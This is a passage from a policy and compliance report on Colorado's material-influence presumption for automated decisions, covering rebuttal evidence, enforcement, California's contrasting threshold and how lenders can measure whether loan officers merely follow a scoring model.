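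An organisation can rebut the presumption with evidence about how the person decided. As evidence, Staney lists an independent review of substantial information other than the score, enough time for that review, the authority to conduct it, and expertise in the subject. A decision that departed from the output is also relevant. The hiring manager in the example can probably rebut the presumption by documenting the review, but a manager who hires the top-ranked candidate without looking at anything else cannot.

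Under its first standard, the August proposal also accepted a documented and consistently applied rule, such as a minimum grade, as rebuttal. This could have distinguished Officer C, who copied the recommendation, from Officer D, who applied an income floor but left an identical log. The lender could have rebutted the presumption for D's decisions if it had documented the income floor in advance and applied it consistently.

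#### What follows from material influence

A finding of material influence means that the Act's duties apply, not that the lender broke the law or discriminated against anyone. Staney reports that the organisation must give a rejected applicant an explanation within 30 days and complete any requested human review, without help from AI, within 45 days.

The explanation has to describe the part the score played. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* also required a description of any human reviewer's role. One example was an employer who tells a candidate that the automated score and the interviewers' scores had equal weight. A lender that tells every applicant "an officer considered your whole file" needs evidence that an officer did. If officers never opened the bank statements, the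 log could show that the explanation was wrong.

#### Objections from both sides

Business groups objected to the presumption's reliance on matching outcomes. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, said that this reliance "conflates correlation with causation". A trained reviewer who independently reached the same answer as the software would fall under the presumption, so the rule would penalise accuracy. The October draft had adopted the second, more lenient standard but kept the matching condition.

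Crenshaw is right that matching outcomes do not prove influence. But a presumption only determines who has to produce evidence, and the lender has far more of it than the applicant. The matching condition also gave officers an incentive to reverse recommendations, even at random, because doing so took the decision outside the presumption. Without the condition, that incentive disappears and agreement is no longer treated as a sign of influence. However, the presumption also becomes broader, which the Chamber did not want. Crenshaw had proposed relying instead on the reviewer's authority, understanding and independent review.

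AFSA (2026), the trade association for consumer lenders, also warned that once the requirements were settled, businesses might have two months or less to find and train qualified reviewers, give them access to primary evidence and set up records of their work. The privacy organisation EPIC, however, joined the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay in urging the state to strengthen the rules.

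#### Whether Colorado can enforce the Act

Staney reports that a court order has suspended enforcement. The order was issued in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against the 2024 law. According to Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026), on 27 April the court barred enforcement until 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI must make that request within 28 days of the final adoption of rules under the 2024 law or any replacement. If the adoption on 19 November started that period, xAI's deadline is 17 December 2026.

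It is unclear whether the order suspends enforcement of the new Act. Proskauer describes the ban as applying to the 2024 law, and the passage it quotes about replacement legislation concerns the deadline for xAI's request. However, the attorney general told the court that he did not intend to enforce the 2024 law or a replacement until the rulemaking ended. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the order protects companies from penalties and investigation for alleged violations up to the end of the 14 days. A lender should get legal advice on whether that protection covers the new Act before delaying its preparations.

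Even without the order, enforcement might start slowly. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and organisations have 60 days to correct a violation. Crenshaw reports that the department promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt, but objects that this promise does not bind later decisions. A new attorney general will also soon take office. Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold* reports that Griswold won November's election.

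### California's higher threshold

California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, but they apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. This means that a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A person's involvement counts only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

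An officer who reads the file and gives the score some weight can satisfy all three conditions, so the decision would fall outside California's rules. In Colorado, the same decision could still fall under the Act because the score influenced it. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, objected to this difference and asked Colorado to presume that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the Act when a person keeps full authority over the decision.

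### Why material influence is easier to show than merely following

Officers merely follow the recommendation only if it changes their decisions and the facts of the case have no separate effect. The causal part of material influence requires only that the recommendation has a more than negligible effect on their decisions.

To show that officers merely follow the score, the analyst has to rule out an effect from every other relevant fact, including facts nobody logged. One convincing exception, such as the fraud notes, shows that this isn't true of every decision. The score may still have a material influence, because officers can investigate fraud and still decide most other cases by the score.

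The blind reviews at the example lender suggested that the recommendation changed at least 11.1% of decisions, or about 220 of the 2,000 loans. This is substantial evidence of influence, but it does not show that officers ignored the facts on any loan, and it does not identify the 220 applicants. Under Colorado's presumption, an applicant does not have to prove that their own loan was among those changed.

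The Colorado definition may also cover effects that leave the outcome unchanged, because it includes the phrase "meaningfully altering how a Consequential Decision is made". If officers check bank statements much less often when the software recommends approval, the recommendation may be changing how they work, even for applicants who would have received the same decision without it. A regulator could reasonably treat this as influence, although the statute's wording is open to dispute.

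A presumption can also apply when a score's true influence is close to zero. Under a rule like Colorado's, the university in Lee and colleagues' admissions experiment would start with a presumption against it, because officers saw a score for every applicant. The randomised result would be good evidence in rebuttal but would not settle the matter, because the experiment compared the effects of two different scores, not the effects of seeing a score and seeing none.

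### Evidence that has to come from outside the log

The European guidelines, California's rules and Colorado's rebuttal evidence all depend partly on facts about the reviewer that an event log does not contain.

| What the lender needs to show | What the log contributes | What else to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the decision | Past overrides and who made them | Written powers, approval requirements and what happened to officers who disagreed |
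| Competence | Very little | Training records, interviews and results on test files |
| Access to the evidence | Which documents were in the system and who opened them | Screenshots, paper files and checks that officers could see primary documents |
| Enough time | Active time on each file | Caseload targets and estimates of how long a proper review takes |
| Independent analysis | Notes, and any judgement recorded before the score appeared | Blind second decisions and interviews |

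Officers' authority to override the model is particularly easy to misread. The software may give every officer an override button while managers discourage anyone from using it. If two officers made all 58 overrides, the other 18 may have lacked permission, or they may have agreed with every recommendation. A written policy that lets officers disagree is also weak evidence of authority if each override lowers their bonus.

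An officer's agreement with the model does not show that the officer is competent. An officer who copies an accurate model will make mostly good decisions without understanding any of them. A record that the officer opened a page also does not show access to the evidence. A page logged as "financial documents" might have contained only the model's summary, in which case the officer would have seen no primary evidence against which to check the score.

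Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, describe a choice between checklists and empirical tests. Checklists are simple, but an organisation can complete one without having effective oversight. Empirical tests measure whether oversight works, but they are expensive and their results depend on the setting. The organisation also has to decide when to repeat them.

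A lender needs both a checklist and tests with planted errors. The checklist can establish that an officer has written authority and recent training, and the tests can show whether the officer uses that authority and training. The lender should repeat the tests when it changes the model, the threshold or officers' caseloads, because any of these changes could affect how officers work.

### Match the wording to the evidence

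An analyst should conclude no more than the study design supports. A lawyer can then decide whether the finding meets the relevant legal standard.

| Evidence | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| High agreement in the log | "The decisions are consistent with following the recommendation." |
| A recorded fact predicts outcomes among cases with the same displayed score | "There is evidence that officers did not merely follow the score." |
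| Agreement is higher when a random draw lets officers see the recommendation | "The recommendation influenced decisions on average." |
| The same result, plus a large sample in which case facts have a negligible effect and officers miss planted errors that they would catch unaided | "There is strong evidence that officers usually merely followed the recommendation." |

Here is a model finding for the example lender, with invented dates and exclusions.

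> This finding covers personal loan decisions from 1 January to 30 June 2026. Of the 2,700 decisions in the log, the analysts excluded 650 that software made alone and 50 for which they could not recover the recommendation on the officer's screen. Twenty officers made the remaining 2,000 decisions. They agreed with the recommendation in 1,942 cases (97.1%) and overrode it in 58 (2.9%; 95% interval 1.1% to 4.7%, assuming an intraclass correlation of 0.05). Always guessing "approve" would have predicted 70.1% of outcomes. When the software recommended refusal, officers refused 570 of 600 applicants. When it recommended approval, they refused 24 of 100 applicants with a fraud note, which the model could not access, and 4 of 1,300 without one. Other officers reviewed a random sample of 400 files without seeing the recommendation and matched it in 86%. The analysts assumed, without testing, that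 these reviewers judged as the original officers would have done without the score, that the files contained all the important evidence, and that the logged recommendation was the one displayed. They also did not test whether officers had the authority, competence and time to reach a different decision. There is strong evidence that officers did not merely follow the recommendation when a file contained a fraud note. The recommendation probably influenced some decisions, and the best estimate is at least one in nine, but the analysts cannot identify which ones. For loans without a fraud note, the evidence is consistent both with officers copying the recommendation in most cases and with their independently reaching the same view. The results support treating the score as a material influence when the lender prepares for Colorado's Act, which does not apply to decisions from this period. They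 do not establish that the decisions were solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR, or that human involvement was meaningful in the loans without a fraud note. The lender should not rely on such involvement until it has further evidence.
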